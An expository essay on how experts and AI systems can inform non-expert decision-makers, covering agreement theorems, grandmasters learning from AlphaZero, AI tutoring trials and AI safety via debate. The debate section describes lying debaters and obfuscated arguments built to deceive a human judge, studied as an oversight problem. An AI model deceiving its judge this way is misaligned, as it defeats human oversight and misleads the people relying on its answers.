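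The principal needs time to absorb a summary, while it is mostly the expert who needs time to find one. A clearer chart or a longer meeting helps a principal who is short of reading time, but an expert who hasn't found the summary needs a later deadline or an earlier start. Developers of decision aids can start early because many patients will face the same choice, while someone approving the work of AI agents may have to wait for the summary and then take time to read it. Thiokol had a year between the cold flight of January 1985 and the *Challenger* launch, but its engineers couldn't get the data they asked for. Their investigation was slow, and by the last evening they had no time left to finish it.

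The engineers did find a shorter message, not to launch below 53°F, that would have led to the right choice. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would have followed it if he had known of it, though this was easier to say after the accident. Even Hardy was prepared to defer to Thiokol's recommendation. But he and Mulloy challenged the reasons for it, and the best evidence Thiokol could offer in time came from two flights that seemed to contradict each other. Thiokol withdrew the recommendation and advised launching, and Hardy deferred to that.

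## A mathematical model of two parties talking until they agree

Boisjoly couldn't put a number on his concern about the *Challenger* launch. According to a theory that economists and computer scientists have developed since 1976, two ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions can settle a disagreement by trading numerical estimates back and forth, without discussing their reasons. Under those conditions, Boisjoly would have needed to give only numbers. This is an unusually hopeful account of how an expert could inform a principal, but nearly all of it depends on the shared assumptions.

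### Why rational people can't agree to disagree

The people in this theory are *Bayesians*, who assign a probability to every possible state of the world and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as they learn more. The probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence are their *prior*. Two people who start with the same probabilities have a *common prior*.

Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have a common prior and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen completely different evidence. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

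Suppose a car has one of nine equally likely faults, numbered 1 to 9, and only faults 3 and 4 are dangerous. A mechanic's test shows whether the fault is among 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The owner can tell from the noise whether it is among 1–4, among 5–8, or number 9. Each knows which groups of faults the other can tell apart, but not what the other found. The fault is number 1. The mechanic and the owner take turns announcing how likely they think it is that the car is dangerous.

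| Speaker | Estimate | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 1/3 | The fault isn't 7, 8 or 9, or the estimate would be 0 |
| Owner | 1/2 | The fault is among 1–4, or the estimate would be 0 |
| Mechanic | 1/3 | The fault isn't 4, or the mechanic would now be certain of danger |
| Owner | 1/3 | They agree |

The mechanic's second estimate is the same as the first, but hearing it moves the owner's estimate from one half to one third, even though the mechanic has said nothing about the engine itself. The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite.

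### A limit on the length of the conversation

A conversation that eventually ends in agreement might still take a thousand years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson originally suspected that this was why honest people disagree, but he found in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the conversation can be short.

In his model, the parties estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability. They want their estimates to be within ε of each other, except with a small probability δ. Aaronson proved that if they take turns announcing their estimates, they achieve this after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

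His proof tracks how well informed an estimate is by averaging its square over all the states that the parties considered possible at the start. For an event with a prior probability of 50%, someone who knows nothing always answers 0.5, so the average square is 0.25. Someone who knows the truth answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the average square is 0.5.

After each announcement, the listener knows the speaker's estimate as well as their own evidence. Aaronson shows that the scores are then related by:

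listener's new score − speaker's score = average of (listener's new estimate − speaker's estimate)²

As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability δ or more, the right-hand side is greater than δε², so each message raises the score by more than δε². The score can't exceed 1, because no estimate does, so the disagreement must end within 1/(δε²) messages.

| Largest gap (ε) | Chance of a larger gap (δ) | Limit on messages |
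|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |

The limit on messages doesn't depend on how much each party knows. With ε and δ both at 0.1, it is 1,000 messages whether the expert knows a thousand facts or a billion. Exact agreement takes many more messages in the worst case, because the parties have to tell each other everything they know. Aaronson thinks rough agreement would be valuable enough. He writes that the world would be a remarkably different place if any two people could agree, three times out of four, to within 0.25 on the probability of a large rise in sea level.

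An exact estimate could have endless decimal places, so Aaronson also studied shorter messages. In one version, each party says only whether its estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with the estimate of an outsider who had heard the whole conversation. Each message then needs only two bits, and the limit on the number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²). But the constant he proved, which he didn't try to reduce, is 3,072. In the example, that allows about three million messages.

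In another version, the parties round their estimates and add a little random noise. This takes at most 2,000 messages of 12 bits each, or 24,000 bits in total. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour, a person could process them in 40 minutes.

Taking turns isn't always the quickest method either. Aaronson constructed a case in which taking turns requires almost 1/ε² messages, while another procedure requires only one short message from each side. He could not show that any case requires more than about log(1/ε) bits under the best procedure.

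### What the agreement leaves out

The parties end up with an estimate, and they needn't share any reasons for it. The car owner knows how likely the fault is to be dangerous, but still couldn't repair it or assess the next car alone.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Suppose the mechanic knows which of two versions of a part is in stock, and the owner knows which version the car takes. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the part will fit. Both announce 50%, so they agree immediately and stop, although either could have settled the question by saying which version they knew about.

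*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that in some problems, the parties agree at once on what to do but achieve a payoff of at most 2^(−k/2), on a scale that goes up to 1, where *k* is the number of bits that a perfect conversation would need. If 20 bits would have led to the best choice, they get at most about a thousandth of the possible payoff. Continuing until the agreement is stable helps, but in some cases this takes far longer than telling each other everything.

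Bedaywi and colleagues therefore look for a short message that leads to a good decision, whether or not it produces agreement. They prove that if such a message or conversation exists, a computer can find one that works nearly as well in a reasonable time. The length of the one it finds doesn't depend on how much the parties know, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest one that works. Their method is much closer to compression than Aaronson's procedure, but it also assumes that the parties know how likely each combination of observations is.

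Both parties are honest in all these results. A later section discusses advisers with different aims, who could choose their estimates to steer the principal.

The hardest work for the two parties is the thinking between messages. To interpret an estimate, the listener has to consider what the speaker would have said in every other possible state, which depends on how the speaker would have interpreted the listener's previous estimates. Aaronson designed a procedure for parties with limited computing power. Its running time doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶).

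The procedure takes more than 2^36,864 basic steps, a number with over 11,000 digits, even when ε and δ are both one half, which is barely agreement at all. When both are 0.1, the quantity 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion. Aaronson expects better methods to reduce the number of steps a lot, partly because he assumed the parties can't directly imagine the states that fit what they have heard. With the current procedure, a person has time to read the messages but not to work out what they imply.

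### Different starting assumptions

Aaronson found that conversations can be short, and concluded that the common prior is the least realistic part of the theory. Cowen and Hanson had defended the common prior by asking what could have made two people's priors differ. If it was their schooling, they shared a prior before they went to school, and the same reply works for any other experience. If it was their genes, they have to ask why they should trust an opinion they wouldn't hold if their genes were different.

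Aaronson replies that Sunday school teaching partly sets children's priors, rather than just giving them evidence to update a probability they already had for each religion. He also argues that working out what you would believe if you had someone else's prior is very different from adopting that prior.

Aran Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks what happens without a common prior. He treats alignment as a problem in which *N* people and AI systems have to agree on *M* tasks, each with up to *D* possible states. For each task, the parties exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior. They then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's procedure. The number of messages is at most of the order of:

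MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

For one task and two parties, this comes to D + 1/(ε²δ²), ignoring constant factors. The first term is the number of messages needed to reach a common prior. Until the parties agree, every few messages let at least one of them distinguish states it couldn't tell apart before, and each party can divide D states at most D − 1 times.

If 30 yes-or-no features describe a state, D is 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the second term is 10,000, which is ten times Aaronson's limit because Nayebi's bound is looser. At one message a second, finding a common prior would take up to 34 years, and agreeing after that would take less than three hours.

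If two parties knew all the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions between them, they could share them in 30 bits and be finished. The difficult case is when there are some answers that neither knows. Their estimates then depend on how likely they think each remaining combination of answers is, and they can disagree about this even after sharing everything they have observed.

The billion messages are an upper limit for one procedure, so a better one might need far fewer. Nayebi also proved lower bounds, which give the minimum number of messages needed in the hardest cases. These bounds depend on ν (nu), the distance between the parties' priors, which is 0 if the priors are the same. The last column shows the bounds for two tasks and two parties, with 30 features and ε and ν both at 0.1.

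| Procedures covered | Minimum bits, ignoring constant factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) | 27 |
| Those that don't leave the parties' beliefs further apart than they started | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) | 27 |
| Those that build a common prior in a particular way, with each bit having a limited effect | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) | 860 million |

Only the last of these bounds depends on D, and it requires the parties' initial knowledge to have a special structure. So Nayebi has shown that one natural way of building shared background can be extremely slow, but he hasn't shown that every way is. His bounds also describe the worst priors he could construct. If an expert's prior differs from the principal's because the expert knows a general rule, teaching that rule could correct millions of probabilities at once.

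Nayebi also warns more generally about the number of objectives, M, because even the weakest bound grows in proportion to it. In the hardest cases, aligning an AI system with 10,000 human values would take at least a thousand times as many bits as aligning it with ten. He therefore considers agreement feasible only if people settle on a small set of objectives and use the structure of each task. For example, reducing 30 features to the ten that matter cuts D from a billion to 1,024. A facts box makes a similar reduction when it describes a drug by a handful of outcomes.

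He also recommends focusing on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. Parties with limited computing power have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling possible states, so they usually miss rare ones. If their priors differ only over a one-in-a-million hazard, they may need about a million samples to notice. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi said that D is usually exponentially large in practice.

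### What a short message requires

To interpret "one third", the car owner had to know which faults the mechanic's test could tell apart. The announcement of CREST's *4th Paris Workshop on Game Theory and Language* (2026) lists this kind of knowledge among the conditions of Aumann's theorem. An owner who knew nothing about the test would hear the mechanic repeat the same number and learn nothing.

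A common prior requires even more. Aaronson points out that the parties would have to agree on how likely each reading of an ambiguous sentence is, and on how to weigh every kind of evidence. Specialists acquire something like this from years of training in the same field, and the outsiders who tried the GPQA questions lacked it. In this theory, the expertise gap is largely a difference between priors. One engineer can tell another that a seal looks bad and be understood, because both know what seals look like after a normal flight. A manager without that background has to learn it or have a reason to trust the engineer.

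Whether the gap grows as AI improves depends on what the AI learns. If it learns more facts of a familiar kind, Aaronson's limit stays the same. If it starts to use distinctions that people don't have, each new yes-or-no distinction doubles D, so ten multiply it by about a thousand. People might then find it harder to learn from a better AI, even an honest one.

Real people are very different from the ones in these proofs. Aaronson gives the example of Bob, who thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, who thinks there is a 90% chance. If they were Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect that when she tells Bob her estimate, he will raise his to 90% on average. Hardly anyone enters an argument expecting that. In the mammogram studies, most people also got a single application of Bayes' rule wrong, and Aaronson's procedure requires a great many.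 In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson writes that the parties must share a prior, be perfectly honest and rational, and have common knowledge of all this, which he doubts happens often.

For this reason, the discouraging results apply to people more directly than the encouraging ones. If ideal reasoners need a billion messages to solve a problem, a patient and a doctor are unlikely to find it easy, unless they can use some structure that the worst case lacks. But people may be unable to solve even a problem that ideal reasoners can solve in 1,000 messages.

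A track record can sometimes replace the common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor and a predictive model that discuss a series of cases and learn the outcome of each. The model has data on more patients, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They only have to be *calibrated*, not Bayesian, which means that events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This must also hold among just the cases where the other party had just given a particular estimate.

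Collina and colleagues prove that, over enough cases, the two parties will agree to within ε in all but a share δ of them after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. When ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, the same as Aaronson's. If the parties name only the action they recommend, such as a treatment or a test, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds with the same values. Longer conversations also make their final predictions more accurate than either party's first ones.

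An algorithm can calibrate the model's side of the conversation, but the doctor has to be calibrated without help. Both also need many similar cases with known outcomes. A hospital may have thousands, whereas NASA had 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*, none as cold as the launch it had to decide on.

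## Grandmasters and students learning from AI

Nayebi's bounds suggest that people could find it much harder to learn from an AI system that uses distinctions they don't have. Chess and Go are good places to check this, because programs have outplayed the best humans at both games for years and worked out much of their strategy without human help. A strong program can grade people's moves, so researchers can measure whether players improve. Four of the world's best chess players seemed to learn something from such a program. Students are more like a typical principal than grandmasters are, and those with AI tutors have had mixed results.

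### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out sequences of moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for ideas missing from human chess and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

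Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, up to 16,384 in the layers the researchers studied. They treated a concept as a set of weights on those numbers, which gives every position a score. For the concept of space, for example, positions where the player controls more of the board would score higher.

They didn't decide in advance which concepts to look for. Instead, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a sequence that its search had rejected as worse, and looked for weights *v* such that, at every step:

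v · z(preferred sequence) > v · z(rejected sequence)

Here *z* is the list of numbers for the position reached at that step, and v · z is its score. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights would satisfy the inequalities, so they looked for one that used as few of the network's numbers as possible. They also concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, since choosing the move there probably depends on something the program learned late in training.

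Most of the concepts they found this way were of no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from AlphaZero's own games reproduced those concepts' weights no more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games did. By these figures, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 concepts survived both steps. The second check shows that an idea is rare in grandmasters' games, but a grandmaster may still have thought of it.

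### Four grandmasters and their puzzles

All four participants held or had held world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004% of rated players. In the first phase, each looked for the best continuation in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's moves and its calculated continuations. In the third, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Positions were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. Nobody named or described the concepts to the grandmasters, so they had to learn from examples alone.

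An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

An earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16. Summed across the group, the published counts rise from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

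One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a particular concept at first, and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, which tempted Black to advance a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. The detour took an extra move, but the advanced pawn left Black's king slightly exposed. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that players normally avoid because a queen is worth 9 points and the other two pieces only 6 together. After the trade, White stands better if the pawn has advanced but is losing if it hasn't.

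The 2023 version also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, in which a player has more space but less material (fewer or less valuable pieces). This goes against the habit of counting material, but so does the queen sacrifice, so a clash with human principles can't fully explain why some concepts were harder to learn. Schut and colleagues say that overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty, among other factors, may have affected the scores.

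### Whether the grandmasters learned the concepts

The test positions were new, so the grandmasters can't simply have remembered the answers, but luck is harder to rule out. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far luck could have shifted the average) of 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for that mix of rises, ties and falls. The improvement is still probably more than luck, but it is less certain than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

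The study also had no control group. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, rather than to apply particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious moves anyway. Their tests on the earlier version of AlphaZero still give some reason to take the possibility seriously, because training that program on examples of one concept also made it better at random positions from AlphaZero's games. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts would have helped to separate the two explanations.

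Even if the gains were entirely general, the grandmasters would have learned something from a superhuman program. The study therefore gives modest evidence that top experts can learn some superhuman knowledge, even when nobody can put it into words. The researchers also struggled to describe the concepts, and warn that their explanations may not fully capture them.

The study by Schut and colleagues provides no evidence about novices. They recruited champions because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these ideas, and they note that other players might need different teaching. A grandmaster already has tens of thousands of patterns in memory and can see why a single pawn matters. A beginner would need to learn most of that first. Mathematicians who hope that AI will explain its own proofs are more like the grandmasters, at least in their own specialities.

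### Go players after AlphaGo

Many more experts have learned from AI at Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Players could see AlphaGo's moves but not how it had chosen them. In October 2017, Leela Zero and similar programs became freely available. Players could then try any move and see how the program would answer it and how the move changed the program's estimate of who would win.

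*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compared 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals with the moves the program Leela Zero would have made. By the program's estimate, a human move left the player, on average, 3.5 percentage points less likely to win than the program's move would have. This gap hardly changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, but it fell markedly once players had programs they could consult. Professionals who couldn't use the programs because they were doing military service did not improve, which makes it more likely that the programs caused the gains, rather than something else that changed at the same time.

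In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves played by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these new moves became associated with better play. In *Computers and chess masters* (2024), Bilalić, Graf and Vaci describe another Go study, by Choi and colleagues, in which the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

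Chess players may have gained less from the same technology. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of play improved fairly steadily over four decades, but that the neural-network programs of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated of them, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player" in style. One explanation is that chess players had already been learning from strong computers for twenty years, so they had less left to learn from better ones. But the data ended in 2021, only a few years after the new programs came out.

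These gains are small compared with the remaining gap between people and AI. Jacobs reports in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that the chess program Stockfish is rated almost 800 points above Carlsen's peak. By the standard rating formula, he could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against it. The Go studies can't show whether people are catching up with AI in general, because they measured everyone against a fixed program while newer programs kept improving.

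### Better understanding or better memory

People disagree about whether Go players now understand the game better or have memorised more good moves. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, disputes even that players have improved, arguing in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the data in the 2023 study show AI had a minimal effect on human play.

The strongest evidence for memorisation is that Shin, Kim and Kim found improvement in the first 50 moves of a game but none in moves 51 to 140, where players had the most room to improve. Openings repeat from game to game, so players can memorise them, but by the middle of a game the two players have usually reached a position that neither has seen before. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that top players now study and use corner patterns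 that a later version of AlphaGo invented.

Players have also chosen the same moves as the programs much more often since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests this may be due to copying. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, plays the AI's preferred move more than 37% of the time. But these matches can't show whether players are copying the AI or understand the position, because a player who understood it would often choose the same move.

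Shin, Kim and Kim point out that players improved only when they could see the programs' reasoning, and take this as a sign that players were understanding the moves rather than just memorising them. This is suggestive, but the programs that showed their reasoning also gave players far more to memorise. AlphaGo had shown its moves in a limited number of games, while Leela Zero could supply an answer for any position a player entered.

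The 2023 study tested in five ways whether players improved by memorising the AI's moves, and argues that memorisation alone doesn't explain the improvement. The essayist Henrik Karlsson, who wrote about the study that year, reports an estimate that about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from the AI, and the other 60% from moves that differed from the AI's choice.

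People who teach and play Go see both happening. Ryu Dong-wan, a professional who trains about 30 young players, warns in an interview with the South Korean newspaper 경향신문 (Kyunghyang Shinmun), *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, that pupils who keep getting quick answers from AI may lose the ability to think for themselves. He tells them to work out why a move is good instead of memorising it. In 세계일보 (Segye Ilbo), *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, an official of the Korean Go association says that players often leave the AI's sequence because they can't follow it all the way, and that a fight in the centre of the board often starts at that point.

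A principal who faces the same decision many times can do well by memorising what an expert would do. But a minister or a company director more often faces a situation that resembles earlier ones without matching any of them, as a Go player does at move 80. Professionals with superhuman teachers showed no visible improvement in that part of the game.

### AI tutors for students

Ordinary learners have more to gain than professionals, because the material is already in textbooks and the AI only has to teach it well. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with classroom teaching for 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in a class where students worked through problems together with experienced instructors, in an order that depended on their group. On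 tests straight after the lessons, students scored higher on the topic they had studied with the tutor, by between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations in the main analysis.

This is a large effect, and the comparison was with good teaching rather than an ordinary lecture. But the instructors had put a lot of work into the tutor. They wrote instructions that made it take students through each problem one step at a time, and supplied the correct solutions so it wouldn't have to work them out. A principal who asks a general chatbot about an unfamiliar subject gets none of this preparation. The students were also learning material that experts had already organised into a one-hour lesson.

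A World Bank trial in Nigeria, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* by Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025), covered a longer period. Secondary school students used a chatbot to study English in twelve 90-minute sessions after school, with teachers supervising. After six weeks they scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students who hadn't been offered the programme, and 0.31 higher on a wider test that included computer skills and knowledge of AI. The other students had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the 18 extra hours of study rather than the chatbot.

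Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi (2025) compared an AI tutor with human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. In the trial, 165 students from five British secondary schools got help by text message when they made mistakes in mathematics. Human tutors checked each of the AI's messages before sending it, and approved 76% with little or no change. Students who had this help solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, while those who had only human tutors solved 60.7%. The trial was small and exploratory, but it suggests that a supervised AI tutor can be about as good as a human one, and possibly slightly better.

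### Practising with AI and working without it

The most important warning comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without notes or computers. During practice, some students had only their books, some had an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, and some had a version instructed to give hints rather than answers. Teachers had supplied that version with solutions and common mistakes for each problem.

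| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score without help, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many students with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer. They did better during practice but learned less, and they didn't realise it. The hints removed the harm, but students who had more than doubled their practice scores still did no better in the exam than those who had used books.

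The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, so some students may have learned its mistakes. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. That could make them better teachers, but it also gives students less reason to check an answer or try the problem themselves.

The harm can last for weeks. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), André Barcaui had 120 undergraduates study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%. Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found that students with access to AI were still slightly ahead after a week. Their results and the Turkish ones suggest that the effect on learning depends a lot on whether students use AI for explanations or to do the work.

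*How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* argues that players who click through a program's brilliant moves absorb little from them and underestimate how lost they will be without the program. Before a decision, asking a principal to apply an AI adviser's explanation to a new case would therefore test their understanding better than asking whether the explanation made sense.

### How much faster people learn

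The Harvard trial gives the clearest measure of speed. The median student spent 49 minutes with the AI tutor, while the class took 60 minutes, about 1.2 times as long. The median test score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 after the tutor and 3.5 after the class, so students learned about 2.9 times as much per minute with the tutor. That calculation assumes that learning is proportional to time, and it covers only what students remembered immediately afterwards.

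De Simone and colleagues report a much larger figure, equating the gains from their six-week programme with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. But the figure is large partly because students in poorer countries typically learn little in a year of school, and the trial didn't test what a human tutor would have achieved in the same sessions. In the Turkish trial, by contrast, students with the ordinary chatbot learned less in the same amount of time.

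Chess offers a rough measure over a longer period. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, a record that lasted until 1991. Bilalić and colleagues report that the record has since fallen to 12 years and 4 months, which they attribute to the combination of strong chess programs, home computers and the internet. If both record holders had started at age five, the time taken to become a grandmaster would have fallen from ten and a half years to a little over seven, a factor of about 1.4. This compares two prodigies, so it is weak evidence of how quickly most people learn.

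No trial has shown that AI can teach a novice a whole field several times faster than usual. If the factor of 2.9 from a one-hour physics lesson held for any amount of study, half an hour with an AI tutor would teach as much as almost an hour and a half in class. That might be enough to explain a single unfamiliar concept in a decision, but ten years of training would still take almost three and a half years.

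## Non-experts judging debates between AI systems

Even with a good AI tutor, a beginner would need years to learn a specialist field. A principal can use a *debate* to try to avoid most of that learning. Two AI systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments until they disagree only about a small point, which a non-expert judge then decides.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such debates and illustrated them with Go. A beginner can't tell whether a move recommended by AlphaZero is good. But if another copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and the two play on to the end of the game, the beginner only has to count the score. Later work at OpenAI aimed to let people get correct and helpful answers from experts without being experts themselves (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*).

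### Narrowing a dispute to one point

Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues intended the verdicts mainly as a reward for training AI systems. If honest answers reliably win, a system trained this way should learn to give them, and could then answer questions without a debate.

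A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument, with each side choosing the reply it expects to be most damaging. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and another, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, and Alice and Bob don't list all the other differences between the two places, such as the beaches and the weather.

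Irving and colleagues show that the same method can settle a question with too many parts to check, such as the number of primes in a large range. (A prime can be divided only by 1 and itself.) Suppose Alice says there are 82,026 primes up to 1,048,576, which is one too many, and Bob disputes her count.

1. Alice has to say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half.
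2. If the two figures add up to 82,026, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob picks that half.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob picks again.
4. After 20 rounds, only one number is left. If it is 1,000,001, Alice has to claim that it is prime, and Bob can answer that it equals 101 × 9,901.

The judge does 20 additions and one multiplication, and never looks at the other million or so numbers.

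Debate relies on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This can be proved for the prime count. A false total must contain a false part, which Bob can find. If the total is true, Alice can give true figures at every step, so Bob has no error to expose. Nobody has such a proof for most questions that people care about, so researchers have to test the premise.

In a small test, Irving and colleagues used a computer program as the judge. It had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Part of the improvement came from the judge having to choose between only two digits instead of ten.

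The judge of the prime debate learns that 1,000,001 isn't prime, but almost nothing about how to count primes. That is enough to reject Alice's total, so debate can be closer to verification than to teaching. Samuel Bowman set out a more ambitious hope in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that every answer people rely on would rest on something a human fully understood, with little deference to the AI.

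### Twenty-three bits out of a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Their measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits that a judge has to inspect to be sure of reaching the right verdict. They apply it to yes-or-no questions that a *circuit* can answer. A circuit is a network of simple parts called gates, each of which combines two bits into one by a fixed rule, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". If the circuit has *s* gates, then:

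bits the judge has to inspect ≤ log₂(s) + 3

Suppose the circuit has a million gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, a million bits in all. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob gives the number of such a gate, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, looks up Alice's values for that gate's output and two inputs, and checks them against the gate's rule. The judge reads 23 bits in total. Each doubling of the circuit adds one bit, so a billion gates would take 33.

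At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, a person would need a little over two seconds to take in 23 bits and about 28 hours to take in everything Alice wrote. The judge can read so little because Bob does all the searching. Unlike the parties in Aaronson's model, the judge and the debaters don't need a common prior, because the judge only applies a rule that everyone already knows. The 23 bits can't be reduced by much, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to inspect at least 20 bits.

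The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob finds a mistake whenever there is one. It also assumes that the judge knows the circuit and reads every inspected bit correctly. The verdict depends on a single gate, so one error can reverse it. A judge who misread 1% of bits would misread at least one of the 23 in about a fifth of debates. Many decisions people face, such as whether a side effect is worth risking, have also never been written down as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge would have to inspect if the debaters had limited computing power or if the answer depended on human values.

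Debaters with limited computing power face the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) discuss in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. One debater, Alice, may be able to produce a false argument with so many parts that her opponent, Bob, can't find the mistake in a reasonable time. Li and colleagues propose banning fragile arguments. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers about it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do, but the true number is below 50. Then at least 17 of her 66 papers are wrong or don't support the assumption. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a bad one, and checking 11 raises that chance above 95%.

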